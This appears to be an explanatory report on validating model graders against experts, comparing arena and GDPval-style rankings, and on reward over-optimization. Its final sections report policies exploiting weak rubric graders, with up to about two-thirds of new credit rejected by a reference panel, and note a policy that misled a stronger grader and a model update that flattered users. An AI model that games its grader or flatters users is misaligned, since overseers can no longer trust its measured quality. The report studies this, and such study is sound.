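Mathematical proofs fall between single criteria and whole professional deliverables, because a proof is either valid or not, but only someone with the right training can tell. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, used 48 assessors with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, who worked more than 1,000 hours in total. Each assessor graded only problems from the field in which they publish.

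High raw agreement can mean very little when most outputs fail. In the validation sample of *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), people passed only about 30% of the proofs, so a grader that failed every proof would match them 71.5% of the time, more often than GDPval's experts agreed with each other. The paper notes that such a grader has a kappa of 0.

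*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic olympiad problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. These correlations are based on each model's average grade, across 14 models and 840 solutions, so errors on individual proofs can largely cancel out. The paper recommends that people continue to verify individual grades.

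For individual proofs, the correlations are lower. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared model graders' marks with human marks from 0 to 7 on 90 proofs. A single grading by Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, had a correlation of 0.563. Averaging five Nemotron gradings raised the correlation to 0.726, and combining Nemotron with Gemini raised it above 0.8. Averaging helped because much of Nemotron's error was random.

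The same study found that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 differed consistently when grading identical proofs with identical rubrics. Version 2.5 gave 0.34 points more on average. It gave partial credit to proofs that 3.1 marked as zero, and it withheld full marks from others. Version 3.1 was closer to the human marks on every measure, so in this case the newer model was the better grader.

A more capable model is not always a better grader, though. In the medical test by Hisada and colleagues, GPT-6.1-Sol came last of the nine configurations with 0.795, and it scored whole answers 0.22 lower than the physicians did on average. Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the physicians more closely with its reasoning switched off than with it on. Among the graders that *PRBench* tested on law and finance, GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.61 with experts, compared with 0.54 for the newer but smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

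Help from a model can compromise the experts' independence. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) worked from anonymized copies of proofs. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict. The researchers found no significant change in how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts. Any study that gives its experts a model assistant could run the same check.

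Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of expert as on the choice of grader. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well AI agents plan experiments. Two experts each marked 60 records of the agents' work without knowing which model had produced them or how the grader had scored them. Across the ten models, the grader's scores for experiment design correlated at 0.82 with one expert's marks and 0.58 with the other's. The researchers had set 0.70 in advance as the threshold for strong agreement, so the grader would have passed if they had recruited only the first expert and failed if they had recruited only the second.

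Small samples can make a grader look better than the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), participants compared ten pairs of machine-written research reports with the sources hidden. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Taken literally, these figures give a relative skill of 0.18/0.08, or 2.25, which would mean that GPT-5.5 picked the better report 95% of the time and the experts 70%. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and at 54% the relative skill would be 0.5. Tastes shared by GPT-5.5 and the experts could also have raised the 68%, especially since language models wrote all the reports.

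### Better than non-experts

Some studies instead test whether a model grader can replace people without special training. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), measured how far graders' scores were from experts' scores, as a percentage of the scoring scale. GPT-4.1's average error was 12% on 48 biology answers and 13% on 235 school essays. The average error was 19% for research assistants with little biology training who graded the biology answers, and 16% for administrative assistants who graded essays. Each group had only three people, and the difference in biology was not statistically significant after the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders.

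These results are now mostly of historical interest because the graders were of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generation, and the biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Doing better than non-experts also doesn't show how close a grader comes to an expert. For example, a lawyer checking a lease memo can notice a missing clause that both an office assistant and a model would overlook.

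The report's comparison of instructions is more likely to remain useful. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the original rubric, generally matched or outperformed more elaborate ones. The gap was largest when graders judged whether models had complied with harmful requests. GPT-4.1's error was 10% with the original rubric, 24% when the researchers split it into weighted sub-criteria, and 44% when a model rewrote it in more detail. Changing the prompt can therefore matter more than changing the model, and a developer who edits a grader's instructions needs to validate the grader again.

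### Whether the grader knows the answer

The best predictor of agreement in these studies is whether the grader has a correct answer to work from. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions that financial professionals wrote with full solutions, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three experts marked each of 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of those models also served as graders, so the experts' marks showed which questions each grader could answer correctly.

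One question is how a two-year telephone lease starting on April 1 affects the customer's accounts to December 31. The customer pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. Under the simplified rule for low-value items, the customer spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. An answer of $3,000, the amount paid by December 31, would look reasonable to anyone who did not know the rule, and a grader that would have made the same mistake would have no basis for marking it wrong.

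The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the experts when it had to pick the correct one of two answers.

| What GPT-4o received as a reference | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving the grader an expert's answer as a reference almost closed the gap between the two kinds of question. Using GPT-4o's own answer instead widened the gap, because the grader then compared both candidates with a false answer.

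A reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the five graders was 0.69 with expert-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had altered to make them wrong. Flawed references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references they checked, all written by GPT-4, had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

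GPT-4o dates from 2024, but a current grader will also often lack the correct answer on tasks the policy gets wrong if it is no more capable than the policy. Expert reference answers are a good remedy when a task has a correct answer. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing a care plan or slide deck, a rubric is only a partial substitute for a reference.

The highest agreement rates come from studies in which the grader mostly has to compare responses with a reference answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested whether models recall obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as either August 26 or August 27, 1910, and a complete answer names both dates. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the verified answers and classified each response as complete, partial or failed recall. It agreed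 with human annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of the responses from four frontier models, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88.

This result doesn't conflict with the 66% in GDPval, because the graders had different tasks. The annotators here were three graduate students in computer science and AI, not historians or biographers, and they needed little specialist knowledge to check whether a response contained two given dates. Agreement was 92.8% for Kimi K3, the model with the best recall, slightly above the four-model average of 92.2%. But when the task is to recall listed facts, stronger outputs don't become harder to check.

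*SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to a security breach, also gives its graders precise things to look for. A security expert scored the agents' work at 60 checkpoints using the same rubric as three model graders, without seeing their results. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.94. Only one expert took part, so there is no agreement between experts to compare this with. A second expert might have produced a rather different figure, as the experiment-planning study showed.

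### Errors that graders share

Precise references and checkpoints also seem to limit self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was particularly large when a grader had no reference or used its own answer as one, and smaller when it had an expert's reference. In *SecRespond*, no grader gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its own rate of complete recall by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other three models, but this difference is small enough to be chance. GDPval's grader compares whole deliverables, which leaves much more room for self-preference.

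Using a grader from another company removes self-preference but not the errors that models from different companies share. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that these models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. Two later studies are consistent with this, although neither repeats the measurement.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, OLMo 2 32B agreed more with larger models than with smaller ones. When the models judged the coherence of replies, OLMo's average kappa was 0.44 with small models, 0.48 with medium ones and 0.72 with large ones. Its highest kappa was 0.76, with Llama 3.3 70B, but its kappa with the experts in the same setting was 0.21. If the large models had agreed with OLMo because they were all approaching the experts' view, OLMo would have agreed more with the experts too.

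The other is the Japanese medical study, whose two main graders, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each matched the physicians' standard about 85% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 74% of verdicts, but they agreed on 86%. At that accuracy, they could agree this often only if they shared more than half of their errors. The estimate is rough because the 86% comes from a larger set of answers than the one the physicians judged. Some of the apparent errors will also be mistakes in the physicians' standard.

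This limits how much a panel of graders can help. Averaging reduces random errors, which is why repeated gradings by Nemotron helped with proofs, but it doesn't remove errors the graders share. That may be why the ensemble in the clinical comparison matched the specialists less closely than Gemini or Claude did alone.

### Following one grader across generations of models

Testing whether a grader's skill falls as outputs improve requires keeping the tasks, the grader and the pool of experts the same while the outputs change. GDPval partly does this by applying one protocol and one grader to OpenAI models from GPT-4o (released May 2024) to GPT-5 (released August 2025), so a change of method doesn't explain the lower agreement on stronger models. But the pooled relative skill of 0.75 gives more weight to the weaker models, so the figure for GPT-5 alone could be well below it. Researchers could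 calculate relative skill separately for each model without new grading, since the experts' verdicts already exist.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* compared its proof grader with human experts on 170 internal models from work toward a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It reports a correlation across all the models, which can stay high even if the grader starts scoring the latest models too high, because the correlation mostly reflects the large differences between early and late models.

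It is hard to track agreement over time by comparing separate studies. The two checks of HealthBench-style grading, for example, are more than a year apart, but they used different graders, physicians, languages and criteria. Even replacing a grader with its successor can make earlier and later results hard to compare, as happened when two versions of Gemini graded the same proofs. To tell whether a change in agreement comes from the outputs or the grader, a developer who upgrades the grader with each new policy needs to run both the old and new graders on the same expert-graded work.

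## Do preference arenas and expert-graded occupational evaluations rank models alike?

Preference arenas and expert-graded occupational evaluations rank models only roughly alike, and the evidence is limited. In July 2026, Anthropic's models led both the best-known preference arena and an occupational ranking that uses GDPval's tasks, but the order of Google and OpenAI below them differed. Model graders produced the occupational ranking, so it doesn't show which order experts would support. The two rankings also use different tasks and assessors, and most gaps between them have causes other than model graders diverging from expert judgment.

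### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On Arena (formerly LMArena), a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model the rating that makes the recorded votes most probable. The ratings R predict how often model A will beat model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

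If A has a rating of 1500 and B has 1400, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 10 points gives 51%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating wouldn't change them. The Elo system in chess uses the same formula but updates the ratings after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Bradley–Terry ratings don't depend on the order, though many people still call them Elo scores.

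Careless votes, like a grader's random errors, narrow the gaps between models' ratings but don't by themselves change their order. If experts prefer model A's memos to model B's, B can rank above A in an arena only if voters consistently like something about B's memos that experts don't.

Length and formatting are the best-known candidates, and Arena's style control is meant to remove their effect. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for differences between two answers in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold text. If model A leads by 100 points and 60 of them are attributed to its extra length, based on the votes, style control puts the lead at 40, or an expected win rate of 56%. The correction is crude because length can reflect useful content. A lease memo may be longer because it includes the warning about unpaid rent, and style control would discount that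 too. It also doesn't adjust for features it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone.

Arena also publishes separate rankings for expert-level requests and for occupational fields such as law and medicine. It sorts requests into these categories but doesn't check voters' qualifications. A tenant who pastes in a clause from her lease can vote on the legal answers without knowing whether either is right.

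### The experts' order in 2025

The table shows how GDPval's experts rated Claude Opus 4.1, which came first, and the four OpenAI models in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues. The last column converts each success rate to a rating using the formula above, with the professionals at zero.

| Model | Success rate against professionals | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | −17 |
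| GPT-5 | 39.0% | −78 |
| o3 | 35.2% | −106 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | −155 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | −338 |

Claude's figure counts ties as successes, while the paper defines the other four as outright wins, so the table may overstate Claude's lead.

Anyone who sets this order beside an arena's has to match the versions of the models. "GPT-4o" is the difficult case. Arena rated dated versions for developers and also a ChatGPT version that OpenAI kept changing, including an April 2025 update that OpenAI soon withdrew because it flattered users. The usual way to compare two orders is Spearman's rank correlation:

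rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose an arena ranks the five models as the experts did, but someone looks up the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, which comes third, instead of the version the experts graded. That moves GPT-4o by two places and o3 and o4-mini by one each, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the correlation falls from 1 to 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

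Rankings also depend on the type of output. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did best on pure text and Claude did best on every other file type, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, though they caution that the text tasks come from different occupations. A text chat arena therefore tests the kind of output on which experts ranked GPT-5 above Claude. Instructions can also change a model's score. Telling GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points, or about 36 rating points at that level, compared with a gap of 61 points between GPT-5 and Claude in the table.

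Gemini 2.5 Pro was at or near the top of Arena's text ranking for much of 2025. In GDPval, however, it frequently promised files that it did not provide, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. A voter who asks for a travel plan in a chat window will rarely discover these faults.

OpenAI has continued to publish GDPval scores for newer models. When it announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, according to expert human judges. It matters who graded each published score, because OpenAI also has an automated grader for the same tasks, and a score from that grader would be a different measurement.

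### Arena and GDPval-AA in July 2026

The most convenient occupational ranking for 2026 models is GDPval-AA, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis has models attempt GDPval's 220 public tasks and uses other models to grade the results. *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, reproduces the ratings from July 1, 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* gives Arena's standings from July 7. Four companies appear in both rankings, and we can compare them using each company's best-placed model.

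| Company | Best place in Text Arena | Best GDPval-AA rating | Order in Arena | Order in GDPval-AA | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1890 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 7 | 1658 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1769 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | below 1620 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. With only four companies, this is weak evidence of agreement, because 4 of the 24 possible orders would give 0.8 or more, a one-in-six chance if the order were random. The comparison also doesn't always use the same model for each company. Anthropic's leader on Arena was Claude Fable 5, which was not on the July 1 GDPval-AA list, so Anthropic's GDPval-AA rating is for Claude Opus 4.8.

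The two sources agree on first place but swap Google and OpenAI below it, so The Decoder's conclusion that they track each other holds only for first place. The tasks probably explain the swap more than the voters do. Arena also ranks agents, which carry out longer jobs with tools. In that ranking, Fable 5 scored 16.58% above the average model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 8.66% above it. OpenAI's best model ranked tenth in text chat but much closer to the top in both the agent ranking and GDPval-AA, where the tasks resemble work.

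### Why the orders can differ

Task length is the simplest explanation. GDPval's tasks take professionals hours to complete. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A model that excels at short requests can therefore lose its lead on longer ones. Arena voters also have much less to examine than GDPval's assessors and can decide as soon as both answers have appeared.

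Developers can also choose which models to submit. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that reached second place, but the version it released ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. It argued that large companies gained an unfair advantage by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open models combined.

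Arena disputed several of the paper's figures and its account of the advantage. It replied that a released model's public rating comes from new votes, which cancel out a lucky result in private testing, and that a company submitting more models isn't treating the others unfairly.

The reply is right about luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each private rating has a standard error of 10 points. The top-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is, and new votes will remove all of that advantage. But variants usually differ in how much voters like them. If those real differences also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated variant will keep an advantage of about 14 points after release because voters do prefer it. Experts may not, since the developer chose it by popular vote, which is a mild form of training against the arena.

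### What arena votes have to do with model graders

Arena votes affect model graders through reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A reward model trained on these votes learns the voters' tastes along with their good judgment. If voters overrate confident memos, the reward model will score those memos too highly, and a policy trained to maximize that score will learn to write them.

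To measure how much a developer can gain from arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of arena-like requests with a model grading the answers. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. No expert reviewed the answers, so this gain doesn't show that they became more accurate.

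A grader's scores can also reflect popular taste when researchers select the grader for agreement with votes. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B matched people's preferences well but was poor at identifying correct answers. A wide gap between arena and expert rankings would therefore be evidence against graders built or chosen using votes. It would be weaker evidence against a grader like GDPval's, which OpenAI trained to imitate experts.

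### GDPval-AA: the same tasks with model graders

GDPval-AA removes the difference in tasks by giving models the same tasks used in GDPval's expert grading. Each model works in a sandbox with code and web access and submits finished files. A model grader then reads the request, the reference files and two anonymous submissions, and chooses the better submission.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was the only grader for GDPval-AA. It put GPT-5.2 first with a rating of 1428, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 1399, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis later replaced the grader with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called for an end to reporting the benchmark. He praised the company's openness but argued that having Gemini judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing", according to *Ethan Mollick Criticizes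 GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), an AI-generated news report from gentic.news.

Mollick objects that a single grader's scores may reflect its own biases, and that developers can train on tasks that everyone can download. Artificial Analysis later changed both features, although its announcements didn't mention him.

#### From one grader to three

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a rotating panel of three graders, raised the limit on model turns per task from 100 to 250, and set the rating of human professionals' work at 1000. One of the three graders judges each comparison, so the rotation spreads their individual preferences across the comparisons without requiring them to agree. By November the panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Only Gemini grades tasks with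 audio or video.

Switching to the panel made little difference to the gap between the two models that can be compared directly. Just before the change, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, a gap of 121 points, which implies a 67% win rate for Opus. Under the panel, they scored 1638 and 1531, a gap of 107 points, which implies 65%. Gemini's ranking of this pair was therefore not specific to Gemini, though experts might still disagree with all three graders.

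The human rating of 1000 allows a rough test of that. By the rating formula, Claude Fable 5, at 1818, should beat a professional 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 should do so 95% of the time. But GDPval's experts agreed with each other in only 71% of comparisons. For 99% of individual expert verdicts to favor Fable 5, its work would have to be so much better than a professional's that experts almost never disagreed about it. That is possible, but it is a strong claim to rest on model graders. The predicted win rates may be too high partly because of the method, since a rating also depends on comparisons with other models, and errors can build up across such a large rating gap.

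Among older models, GDPval's experts and GDPval-AA's graders both put GPT-5 above GPT-4o, but the graders put them much further apart. The experts' success rates imply a gap of 260 points, or an 82% win rate for GPT-5 over GPT-4o. On GDPval-AA's July 2026 scale, systems-analysis.ru lists GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting with 1294 and GPT-4o with 348, a gap of 946 points that implies a win rate of more than 99%. The models used different tools in the two tests, and the GPT-4o versions may differ, which could explain much of the discrepancy. But in the clinical comparison described earlier, model graders also rated systems further apart than specialists did, even under matched conditions.

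Two models are too few for a rank correlation. Agreement on their order is also weak evidence, because almost any grader would put GPT-5 above GPT-4o. A useful comparison would need experts' verdicts on models of similar quality.

#### Out of the main index

Addressing the public tasks took longer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private test material in its main index from 20% to 40%, saying this would make the index harder to game, and cut GDPval-AA's weight from 20% to 10%. It dropped GDPval-AA and raised the private share to 60% in version 5.0, which ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* dates to October 28. Version 5.0.1 also left out GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis now reports separately.

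The top three models are very close in the latest ratings from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from late November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. Claude's 10-point lead over Kimi corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%. No OpenAI model is among the first 15 entries, although OpenAI supplies one of the three graders.

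The main index separates the same models much more clearly. ITHome reports version 5 scores of 58 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also reports that the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, which it attributes to developers losing points they had gained by optimizing for public questions. That is plausible, but version 5 also changed the mix of tasks and gave more weight to difficult coding and science, where the open models may be weaker. To isolate the effect of public tasks, someone would have to write new tasks in the style of GDPval and see whether Kimi still matched Claude.

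Artificial Analysis has also changed how it anchors the scale. It used to set professionals at 1000, but since September it has set a DeepSeek model at 1600, so readers can no longer tell from a rating of 1866 alone how the work compares with a person's.

The company has also adopted Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable graders. Suppose a grader picks the truly preferred submission 90% of the time. If model A wins 64% of its comparisons under that grader, the method gives an estimated true win rate of 67.5% and a lead of 127 points, compared with 100 under the ordinary formula. This corrects sensibly for random mistakes, but if all the graders make the same mistake, their verdicts will agree and the method will treat them as reliable.

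### When experts' preferences change the test

Expert preferences led to a correction in how Artificial Analysis's legal evaluation is scored. The evaluation uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, and model graders check each deliverable against a rubric with a median of 55 criteria. Harvey ran preference studies and found that when two answers were both comprehensive, experts often chose between them based on hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements. The earlier headline score, the share of criteria met, did not reflect this well. In the new version, a task scores zero if the deliverable contains any material hallucination.

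The new check compares a deliverable with the documents in the case file but doesn't cover citations to case law. A lease memo that misstated the tenant's rent would lose its score, but one that relied on an invented court decision could still pass. Even so, the expert comparison worked as a signal should, because the experts' choices revealed something the rubric had missed and the test's developers changed the scoring.

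### The Remote Labor Index

A human-graded evaluation can also give results very different from GDPval's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and game development. Human evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Newer agents have scored higher.

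Only a month earlier, GDPval's experts had rated Claude Opus 4.1 close to parity with professionals. People graded both tests, so the difference can't be due to model graders. The freelance projects were longer and often required visual or interactive work that agents at the time could barely do.

The order of the models at launch also means little. Grok 4 succeeded on five of the 240 projects (2.1%), GPT-5 on four (1.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two (0.8%). One more success would have tied GPT-5 with Grok 4. When nearly every attempt fails, an evaluation can't rank the models or test whether a grader would rank them correctly, though it can show that a kind of work remains out of reach.

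### Which changes would be a warning

A stable gap between chat and occupational rankings is usually no cause for alarm. If Google's models do better in chat than in office work year after year, that is probably because the tasks differ. A fall in ratings may be even less informative. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 1890 to 1638 in June 2026 because Artificial Analysis changed the scale and the graders, while the model itself stayed the same. Changes in order among models whose margins of error overlap, such as the top three in November, are also uninformative.

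A widening gap between arena scores and expert grades deserves more attention when the evaluation method has not changed. Suppose a company's new model scores 100 points higher than its predecessor in an arena with style control on, but experts see no improvement in its work. The company may have trained the model on voters' tastes. This is a warning sign about any grader trained on votes, and the company should check whether such a grader supplied the reward.

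The clearest warning would come from having experts judge the same submissions as the model graders, because differences in tasks could not then explain a disagreement. Artificial Analysis already has thousands of anonymous submissions for GDPval's tasks, along with its graders' verdicts. Experts could compare submissions from two models that the graders separate by about 120 points, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June. If the graders are right, experts should prefer the higher-rated model in roughly two-thirds of the pairs, or slightly fewer if the experts are less consistent. If experts prefer it only half the time, the graders are rewarding something that experts don't value. About 65 independent comparisons could distinguish two-thirds from a half with reasonable confidence. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the graders' ranking was drifting away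 from the experts'.

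## Do gains from training against a model grader hold up under stronger graders?

The gains usually hold up only in part. In most experiments so far, the policy's scores from both its training grader and a stronger reference grader rise at first. Later, the training grader's score keeps rising while the reference grader's score levels off or falls. A more accurate training grader can prevent much of this gap, but it can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important faults. In one study, the policy learned to mislead the reference grader too.

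### The rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization. They needed far more verdicts than they could afford from people, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

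The reference score rose, peaked and fell. In the simplest kind of optimization, the policy writes n answers and the grader picks the best. The gain in the reference score then followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the grader. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, which the policy reaches by submitting about 1,400 answers per request. With 60,000 answers, the gain is only 1.16. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

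Larger graders led to higher peak reference scores. The size of the policy mattered much less, since the scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the reference score as stopping training earlier.

Random errors in the grader would not produce such a fall. Suppose the grader's score is true quality plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and both vary equally. High-scoring answers then owe half of their advantage to quality and half to luck:

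real share of the gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Half of every gain in the grader's score is false, but real quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the grader is wrong in a consistent way about the kind of output that training makes more common.

The amount of preference data also limits how far a developer can optimize. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. Extra data raises the maximum gain slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to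 a million doubles log M but increases the maximum gain by only about 41%.

### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for the same pattern in training with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical requests and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science requests. Each request had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met, as in the lease example.

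In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one training run and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, graded another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers as a reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. The study therefore treats GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

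The researchers checked the panel's reliability by comparing its grades with those of experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy, as measured by F1 score, on the criteria experts passed and on those they failed. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, within the range other studies report for agreement between experts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

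GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it was as good as the panel by the experts' standard. When the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, it is therefore unclear which is right. The comparison also doesn't show how well the panel judges answers from a policy trained against a grader, because the experts marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo under different rubrics.

The three panel members also seem to share many of their errors, which makes the panel closer to one opinion than to three. Each member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, whereas graders with 80% accuracy would agree on only 68% if their errors were independent. This comparison is rough because the agreement and accuracy figures come from different answers.

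### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mean that the policy is getting better, that it is exploiting the grader, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by looking only at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. Every 25 training steps, they computed

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

In an invented example, the policy writes a memo about the café owner's lease at step 100 and again at step 125.

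| Criterion | Weight | Credit at step 100 | Credit at step 125 | Panel at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to leave after year three | 5 | yes | yes | accepts |
| Unpaid rent cancels this right | 3 | no | yes | all three reject |
| How to deliver the notice | 2 | no | yes | accepts |

The reward has risen from 0.5 to 1.0. New credits have a total weight of 5, of which the panel rejects 3, so the exploitation rate is 60%. The first criterion doesn't count because it already had credit at step 100. The measure is conservative in that the rate would have been zero if even one panel member had accepted the warning about unpaid rent.

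The table gives the results on 300 test requests per field.

| Field | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run graded by GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the work for which the policy was newly earning credit. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters began at about the same rate as the smallest policy and also climbed by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors.

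The exploitation rate can also rise without false credits becoming more frequent, if genuine gains slow down. Suppose a grader newly gives 40 points of false credit by chance in every interval, while genuine new credit drops from 60 points to 20 because the policy has little left to learn. The rate then rises from 40% to 67%. This effect can't fully explain the rise here, because the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so false credits must have been accumulating. But a developer who uses this measure should look at the amount of false credit as well as its share.

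Training against the weak grader still improved the policy somewhat by the panel's standard. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 around the middle of the run and ended at 0.36. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the policy's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%.) Training against the strong grader raised the HealthBench score to 0.319, and it stayed near that level. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the peaks might fall at different steps in a second run.

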